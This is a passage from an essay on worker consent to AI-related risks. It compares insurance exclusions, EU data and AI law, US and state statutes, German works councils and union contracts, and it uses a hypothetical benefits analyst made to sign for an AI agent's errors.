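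By April, the large insurers Chubb, Travelers, AIG, W.R. Berkley and Berkshire Hathaway had already filed to use the ISO exclusions or their own versions, as Rosanes reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026). By the middle of the year, state filings contained 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across 49 states. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026) adds that there was "no admitted product" (one from a state-licensed insurer) to replace the lost cover. Many other insurers' policies still don't mention AI, which leaves the parties to argue after a loss about whether those policies cover it, according to his *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026).

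General liability policies mostly cover injury, property damage and advertising claims, so these exclusions would not usually affect a claim over wrong benefits figures. The analyst's employer would instead claim on its professional liability (errors and omissions) policy. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through those policies too. The employer should therefore check whether its policy would cover the $120,000.

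Insurers may still be able to price a risk that they exclude. Lyons compares the current changes to the exclusions that insurers introduced for hacking about 20 years ago, which led to a booming market in separate cyber insurance. Some insurers may likewise want to sell AI cover separately. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

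Still, if professional insurers are this unsure about the risk, the analyst is unlikely to be able to name a fair price for it. The exclusions could also leave her worse off, because an employer that loses its cover has a stronger reason to ask staff to bear the losses, even though they are less able than the insurer to absorb a large one.

### Narrow options and bans

In *Does OSHA Protect Too Much?*, the philosopher Norman Daniels defended a strict standard used by OSHA, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. It required employers to reduce exposure to toxic substances as far as was technically feasible, even if some workers would have preferred extra pay to extra protection. Daniels argued that people who take hazardous jobs often choose from an unfairly narrow range of options, and that offering them extra pay for danger is then close to coercion, or "quasi-coercion" as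 he called it, even if nobody has threatened them.

Like Olsaretti, Daniels looks at a worker's alternatives, but he also asks whether it is unfair that she has so few. On his view, a film stunt performer with a law degree can accept danger freely, but a worker whose town has one employer and whose school prepared her for nothing else may not be able to. His argument explains why someone can fully understand a hazard, accept money for it, and still have a complaint.

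The usual objection to a ban is that it takes an option away from someone who already has too few. A deckhand who accepts a dangerous fishing job because every other job pays less is not better off if the government bans that job. Some ethicists think informed consent is enough to make dangerous work ethical, while others think employers must also provide fair hazard pay (Hughes 2018, *Paying People to Risk Life or Limb*). Someone who agrees with Daniels that the deckhand's options are unfair could still conclude that he needs better options rather than a ban on his best one.

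This reply is much stronger against banning a job than against banning a term in its contract. If a state voided promises to repay AI losses, the analyst's employer would still need someone to prepare benefits figures. In the safeguard example with misinformed workers, the ban would raise the employer's cost by $130 a year per worker, which is unlikely to eliminate many analysts' jobs. Each worker would lose $20 in pay but avoid a $200 expected loss.

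A ban could have larger effects if the tool is riskier. At the higher error rate considered earlier, a repayment promise would cost the analyst an average of $28,800 a year. An employer that had to bear this cost might stop using the agent, which would be the right decision unless the agent saved more than that. If it kept the agent, it might hire fewer analysts or offer smaller raises. The confident analyst who wanted $1,000 for taking the risk could no longer make that deal, and she could fairly complain that the law was protecting her from a bargain she understood.

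A right to refuse unsafe work would also improve a worker's position, by giving her more options. Gibson (1984), in *The Case of the Burnside Foundry*, argues that workers cannot give informed consent to workplace hazards without an effective right to refuse an unsafe assignment. The analyst's equivalent would be a right to refuse to send AI output that she lacks the time or information to check. She could keep her job and use the agent for figures she can verify. Her employer could grant this right in its AI policy, but she could not safely use it without protection from retaliation.

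## Laws with their own standard for workers' consent

A right to refuse unsafe work changes what a worker can do before she agrees to anything, while other laws determine the legal effect of her agreement. Legislatures in Europe and the United States have written several such laws specifically for workers, and they differ widely in how much weight they give to a signature that an employer has asked for. None of them deals with a statement like the analyst's, but a legislature that wanted to regulate such statements would probably start from one of these laws.

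### Consent under European data law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how employers may use information about their staff, such as a log of everything the analyst types into her AI agent. An employer needs one of six legal grounds to use such data. One is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Article 7 lets people withdraw consent at any time. It also casts doubt on consent when a contract depends on permission to use data that the contract doesn't need. Recital 43, in the regulation's preamble, adds that consent should not be a valid ground where there is "a clear imbalance" between the parties. Its example of the stronger party is a public authority rather than an employer.

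The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) extend this reasoning to work. The Board, which brings together the national regulators, thinks an employee is unlikely to be able to refuse her employer "without experiencing the fear or real risk of detrimental effects". Employers therefore shouldn't rely on consent to use most staff data. They may do so only in exceptional circumstances, when an employee will suffer no adverse consequences whether or not she consents. In the Board's example, a film crew is shooting in part of an office, and anyone who doesn't want to appear in the background gets an equivalent desk elsewhere during filming.

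This is a far easier test for a worker to meet than duress. American courts ask whether the employer's threat was improper, and a threat to fire an at-will employee usually isn't. Under the Board's guidelines, it doesn't matter whether the employer had a right to dismiss her. A manager's hint that refusing will hurt her chances of promotion would invalidate her consent, although it usually wouldn't count as coercion under several of the philosophical tests. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the regulators who issue them decide whom to fine.

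In 2019, Greece's data protection regulator, the Hellenic DPA, fined a company in the accounting group PwC over its employee consent forms. The company had asked employees to sign a "Statement of Acceptance of Terms of Personal Data Processing", according to Bloomberg Law's *PwC’s Data Practices Rejected in GDPR Rebuke* (2019). The regulator held that the employees could not consent freely because of the imbalance between them and the company (Hellenic DPA, 2019). The company didn't need their consent, because it was using the data to carry out employment contracts, comply with the law and run its business, and it could have relied on those grounds openly.

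Asking for an unnecessary signature misleads people about their rights, because an employee who thinks her employer is relying on her consent will expect to be able to withdraw it. The regulator added that an employer that has chosen consent can't switch to another legal ground when an employee withdraws it.

The company had also asked employees to acknowledge that the data it held about them was relevant and appropriate to their employment. Under the GDPR, the employer has to show this, so the Hellenic DPA found that the company had transferred its compliance duty to its staff. The DPA fined the company €150,000, about 0.4% of its annual turnover of €41.9 million, and gave it three months to correct its practices.

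The analyst's statement isn't about her personal data, so the GDPR doesn't invalidate it. But her employer acted similarly to the Greek company. The employer chose the agent and decided what it could send without review, then had her sign for the accuracy of the results. If a law or a client contract requires the employer to supervise the agent properly, her signature is no evidence that it did.

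European rules would have made more difference to xAI's tutors. If xAI had relied on consent from tutors in Europe, its notice calling the data a job requirement would have undermined that consent, and a licence with no end date would have been hard to reconcile with the right to withdraw consent. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that European employers often need consent to identify staff by fingerprint or face, and that this consent is freely given only if staff can use another method without negative consequences. Poland doesn't let employers use biometrics to record attendance.

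An employer that can't rely on consent may still use the data if it has another legal ground. The most flexible is "legitimate interests", which lets an organization use people's data without their consent when its reasons outweigh the effect on them. Invalidating consent therefore protects workers only to the extent that the other grounds are narrow.

The EU may soon widen this ground for AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would let companies rely on legitimate interests to train or operate AI systems, subject to conditions, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. A leaked draft from the Council, which represents the member states, contained a similar rule. ETUCE, a federation of education unions, urged governments to reject the rule in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026),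 arguing that it would expose the data of teachers as well as students.

The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has also agreed on a position. The amendments have therefore not yet changed the law on employees' consent.

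If they pass, they will probably affect consent indirectly. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. The proposal doesn't appear to loosen the test for valid consent, but employers would have to meet that test less often. It would let people object to the use of their data for AI training. But an employee would have to come forward to object, and several participants in the Amellio study were afraid to do that.

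### Practices that no signature permits

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces, voices or typing patterns, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has no exception for consent, so an employee can't authorize a camera to assess her mood even if she is happy for it to do so. An employer that breaks the ban could face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

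In its 2025 guidelines on the banned practices, the European Commission excluded general stress monitoring from the medical and safety exceptions. It gave a system for detecting burnout at work as an example of what remains illegal. Amellio, the invented wellbeing app, might therefore be illegal in the EU if it used AI to infer emotions from its wearable sensor, no matter how good its consent screen was.

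The ban also has gaps. An employer may use a camera to detect that a lorry driver is falling asleep, because the Act classes fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. The ban also doesn't cover software that infers mood only from the text of emails, since text alone isn't biometric data. An employer could therefore use such software to learn much the same thing about the analyst, although it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

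The Act regulates most other AI systems for managing or monitoring staff as high-risk but does not ban them. According to RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work*, a tool like the one Meta used to capture its US employees' keystrokes would count as high-risk if an employer used it on workers in Ireland. A provisional agreement described in Loyens & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement* would delay the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

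The United States took a similar approach to lie detectors decades earlier. Under the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, most private employers may not require, request or even suggest that a worker take a lie detector test. The Act covers voice stress analysers and similar devices as well as polygraphs, so it might cover an AI tool that judges an applicant's honesty from a recorded interview.

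Banning the request as well as the requirement makes sense. If employers could still ask, courts would have to decide how free each worker had been to say no, and the experiments in which nearly everyone handed over a phone suggest that outsiders are bad at judging this.

A worker can't waive the Act's protections "by contract or otherwise", except in a signed written settlement of a claim she has already brought under the Act. By then she knows what her employer did and what she is giving up. A waiver in a hiring packet would cover tests that nobody had yet proposed, much as the analyst's statement covers figures the agent hasn't yet produced.

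The Act exempts government employers, and some security and drug companies when they hire. It also lets an employer investigating a theft ask an employee to take a polygraph test if she had access to the missing property and the employer reasonably suspects her. She can stop the test at any time, and the employer can't dismiss her merely for refusing it.

Like the rule against releases for negligent injury, these bans apply even to someone who understood the deal and wanted it. A cashier under suspicion might want to take a lie detector test to clear her name, but unless an exemption applies, her employer cannot legally accept the result, even if she offers it. This restricts her freedom, but the restriction is fairly small given how unreliable the tests are.

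### Consent as a condition of the job

Illinois gives a worker's signature much more effect. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, before collecting a person's fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long. It must also obtain a "written release", which in this Act means written permission rather than a waiver of the right to sue. For employees, the definition includes "a release executed by an employee as a condition of employment".

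An Illinois employer may tell staff to sign or leave, and the signature is still valid. The European Data Protection Board would treat the same ultimatum as proof that the consent was invalid.

Employers that skip the form can pay heavily. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain White Castle, alleged that the company kept scanning her fingerprints for about ten years after the Act passed before asking for her consent. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company breaks the law each time it scans someone without consent. White Castle had estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion under that reading. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated scans. It also confirmed that an electronic signature is enough, so an employer can obtain the release with a click.

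The Act does far more to inform a worker than to protect her freedom to choose. A worker who receives the notice learns what her employer is collecting, but she still can't refuse and be sure of keeping her job.

The Act bars a company from selling a person's biometric data or otherwise profiting from it, whatever that person has signed. An AI tutor in Illinois who signed a form like xAI's might argue that the form's "sub-licensable" licence breaks this rule. She would first have to show that the company had extracted a voiceprint or a scan of her face from the recordings, since the Act doesn't cover ordinary photographs.

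Colorado has tried a compromise. Since July 2025, employers there have been able to make biometric consent a condition of employment only for certain purposes, such as controlling access to secure areas, recording working hours and protecting safety. An employer can therefore use a fingerprint lock on a secure area without negotiating with each employee. For most other uses, employers have to ask for consent without making the job depend on the answer.

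### Time, advice and specific terms

Lawmakers can also accept that workers will sign under pressure and try to improve how they sign. The US Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990 does this for waivers of age discrimination claims. Employers usually request these waivers in return for severance pay. The waiver must be understandable and refer specifically to rights under the federal age discrimination statute. It can't cover claims that arise after the worker signs. The employer must give her something of value that it didn't already owe her and advise her in writing to consult a lawyer. She has at least 21 days to decide, or 45 in a group layoff, and seven days after signing to change her mind. If she later disputes the waiver, the employer has to prove that it met these conditions.

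The Supreme Court enforced them strictly in *Oubre v. Entergy Operations* (1998). Dolores Oubre was a scheduler at a power plant in Louisiana. In January 1995 her manager told her she could improve her performance or leave with severance pay, and she had 14 days to decide. She consulted lawyers, signed a release and received $6,258. She then sued for age discrimination without returning the money.

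Entergy had given her too little time to decide and no time to change her mind, and the release didn't mention the age discrimination statute. The Court held, six to three, that the release couldn't bar her age claim and that she didn't have to return the money before suing. Under ordinary contract law she might well have lost, because she had taken legal advice and then affirmed the release by keeping the payment, much as the employee in *Stott* affirmed his contract.

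If the same conditions applied to AI statements, the analyst's hurried click on a Monday morning would fail nearly all of them. Even if she had a week to decide and an hour with a lawyer, she would need two more weeks. If a legislature copied the rule against waiving future claims, her promise to cover future errors would be invalid however long she had to decide. Her employer could still settle with her after an error, once both of them knew what had gone wrong and how much it had cost.

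British wage law does the reverse for deductions, which a worker can authorize in writing before the event but not after. The two laws address different dangers. A worker who agrees in advance doesn't know the size of the risk, while one who agrees after an expensive mistake may fear losing her job. A legislature worried about both could require her consent at both times, or stop relying on consent and cap what she might owe.

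A better procedure also doesn't improve a worker's alternatives. When the insurer Allstate ended the employment of about 6,200 sales agents, it let them continue as independent contractors only if they released their legal claims against it. In *EEOC v. Allstate* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a company may offer such a bargain. An agent with three weeks to think and a good lawyer would have understood the choice well but would still have had to give up either his claims or his work with the company.

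California's 2024 law on digital replicas puts more emphasis on what the contract says. A digital replica is a computer-generated copy of a person's voice or likeness, realistic enough for people to recognize the person. A clause in a contract for personal or professional services is unenforceable if it allows a replica to do work the worker would otherwise have done in person, it doesn't describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity, and no qualifying lawyer or union represented her. A lawyer qualifies only if he negotiated her replica rights and she signed or initialled clearly stated commercial terms. A union qualifies only if its collective agreement expressly deals with digital replicas.

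A clause has to have all of these defects to be unenforceable. A clause with a specific description can therefore be enforceable even if the worker had no representation, and a vague clause can be enforceable if a lawyer or union represented the worker. A performer with no lawyer might still have to accept a clear and very broad licence to get the part.

The law probably wouldn't help most xAI tutors. Their form was extremely broad, but xAI reportedly wanted their data to train new characters, not to make a recognizable copy of a tutor that could do her job. A similar rule requiring specific terms for AI losses would be more useful to the analyst. Under that rule, "solely responsible for accuracy" would be too vague to make her pay anything, but a promise to repay up to $500 after skipping a check might be specific enough.

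### Agreement through a works council or union

An employee who refuses alone is easy to identify and often easy to replace. Some laws reduce this problem by giving the decision to a body that represents the whole workforce.

German employees can elect a works council, which is separate from a union, in any workplace with at least five permanent employees. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology designed to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. Courts read this to cover any technology capable of such monitoring. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. A worker can't waive her rights under the resulting agreement unless the council approves.

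If the analyst worked in Germany and her agent kept a log of her queries, her employer would have to agree with the works council on who could see the log and whether managers could use it in performance reviews. Since 2021, the council has also been entitled to an outside expert, normally at the employer's expense, when it has to assess AI. An expert with access to the system could learn things about the agent that the analyst could not discover by using it.

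The works council's power depends on whether the employer can monitor staff. In January 2024 a works council asked the Hamburg labour court to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT in a browser through their private accounts. The court refused, partly because the employer couldn't see what staff typed. Using private accounts protected staff from monitoring by their employer, but it also left them to deal with the vendor's consumer terms by themselves.

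A works council can't consent to everything on employees' behalf either. One German employer tested the personnel software Workday with real staff data, including details that its agreement with the works council didn't cover. In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that such agreements must comply with the GDPR's general rules, and that national courts can review whether they do. The employee who brought the case chaired the works council, and he eventually won €200.

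British workers have less say. Collins and Atkinson (2023), in *Worker voice and algorithmic management in post-Brexit Britain*, explain that English law lets an employer choose its technology unilaterally and employees have an implied duty to cooperate with it. A union can use a statutory procedure to make an employer bargain, but only about pay, hours and holidays. A promise to repay AI losses might count as pay, but the choice of agent, or the time staff get to check it, would be harder to include. Collins and Atkinson also point out that employers usually buy such systems from outside vendors, with whom the union has no relationship.

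American unions with enough bargaining power can directly restrict which AI tools employers require workers to use. In 2023, after a 148-day strike, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars film and television companies from requiring writers to use AI that generates written material. A writer may choose to use it if the company agrees. The company may still require other AI tools, such as software that checks a script for plagiarism.

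This makes an individual's consent more meaningful, because a writer who refuses to use AI is exercising a right that the union can enforce. The protection is incomplete because writers move from project to project, and a studio that prefers people who use AI might not hire the others next time. The 2023 contract also ran only until 1 May 2026, so the guild had to negotiate a successor. A statute normally stays in force until a legislature changes it, but a union needs enough power to defend its terms each time it renegotiates a contract.

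Once American workers have chosen a union, the employer can't use individual agreements to undercut the union's contract. If the contract left AI losses with the employer, the analyst's click wouldn't change that. But only about 10% of American employees, and about 6% of those in the private sector, belong to a union. According to *Data Laws at Work* (Dubal, 2025), roughly 77% of workers in EU member states are not in a union. Membership understates unions' influence in much of Europe, where collective agreements often cover people who haven't joined.

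A collective agreement can also bind people who opposed it. In December 2023, about 22% of the actors who voted on their union's contract with the studios rejected it, and some critics thought its rules on digital replicas were too weak. The contract still covers those who voted no, and under California's law it can count as their representation when a studio asks for a replica.

The conflict can be sharper when the union has its own reasons for settling. In *14 Penn Plaza v. Pyett* (2009), the employer of night watchmen in a New York office building brought in a security contractor and moved the watchmen to less desirable jobs. The union dropped their age discrimination claims because it had consented to the contractor. The watchmen tried to sue, but the US Supreme Court held 5–4 that the union's contract validly committed them to arbitration. A union owes every worker it represents a duty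 of fair representation, but courts give it a lot of room to compromise.

These limits are serious, but individual consent has worse ones. A dissenting writer can vote, campaign or stand for office in the guild. The checkbox was the analyst's only way to express a choice, and her employer would probably not have accepted a refusal.

### Consent and subordination

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, argues that European data laws mistakenly treat workers like consumers, whose main interests are privacy, transparency and consent. A consumer who dislikes what she learns about a company can go elsewhere, but a worker needs the wages. The law also lets her employer direct almost everything she does on the job unless a statute or contract prevents it.

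The AI Act requires employers to inform staff about some of the AI systems they use. Dubal sees a form of consent behind this duty, because a worker who stays after learning about a system appears to have accepted it. But for many low-paid workers, she writes, the option of leaving is "illusory", so telling them about the system may achieve very little. She thinks they care more about secure pay, predictable work and dignity, and that a right to information gives them none of these.

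Dubal's main evidence is a pair of lawsuits by ride-hailing drivers against Uber and Ola. The drivers used the GDPR to demand explanations of how the companies' software set their pay, allocated trips and flagged them for fraud. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in their favour. But according to Dubal, the information Ola then supplied was of little use, and the company's rules had changed in the roughly three years since the drivers first asked for them. As of January 2025, Uber was paying penalties and had still not provided an adequate explanation.

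Dubal concludes that legislatures should prohibit harmful practices, as they do when they set a minimum wage or safety standards for machines. For example, she would ban automated systems from setting wages or dismissing people. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, likewise rejects consent as "a meaningful framework" at work and wants clear bans on the most invasive monitoring.

The argument is more persuasive about transparency than about consent. European regulators already treat most employees' consent as invalid, and the Platform Work Directive, a 2024 EU law for people who work through apps, states that nobody can assume their consent is free. Such laws already distinguish workers from consumers. Their weakness is that an employer with another legal ground can often proceed without the worker's consent.

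Transparency can also help workers. Data requests helped some individual drivers get their jobs back, and Dubal accepts that evidence of how tightly the software controls drivers could help them prove they are employees. The analyst could check the agent's work better if she knew its error rates.

But better information wouldn't make it fair to charge her $120,000 if she couldn't afford to refuse the term. Dubal's approach seems right on that question. A legislature could void the promise to repay, as California already does for most losses employees incur in doing their jobs, and separately require employers to share error rates.

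### A form signed under threat of dismissal

If an employer tells a worker that she will lose her job unless she signs, the effect of her signature depends heavily on which rule applies.

| Rule | What counts as consent | What happens to the form |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A free choice that she can refuse or withdraw without penalty | Her consent is invalid, and the employer needs another legal ground |
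| EU ban on emotion recognition at work | Nothing; only medical and safety uses are exempt | No effect, and the practice stays illegal |
| US polygraph act | Only a written settlement of a pending claim can waive her rights | No effect |
| Illinois biometric privacy act | A written release after notice, even as a condition of employment | Valid |
| Older Workers Benefit Protection Act | A waiver that meets every condition on wording, payment, advice and time | Doesn't bar age claims if the employer missed a condition; otherwise she needs another defence, such as duress |
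| California digital replica law | Reasonably specific terms, or suitable representation | Unenforceable if it permits a replica to replace her work and has neither; the threat alone doesn't void it |
| German works council rules | The council's agreement, or a conciliation board's decision | Can't replace the council's agreement |
| Writers Guild contract of 2023 | A writer's own choice to use AI, with the company's agreement | Can't override the ban on requiring AI |
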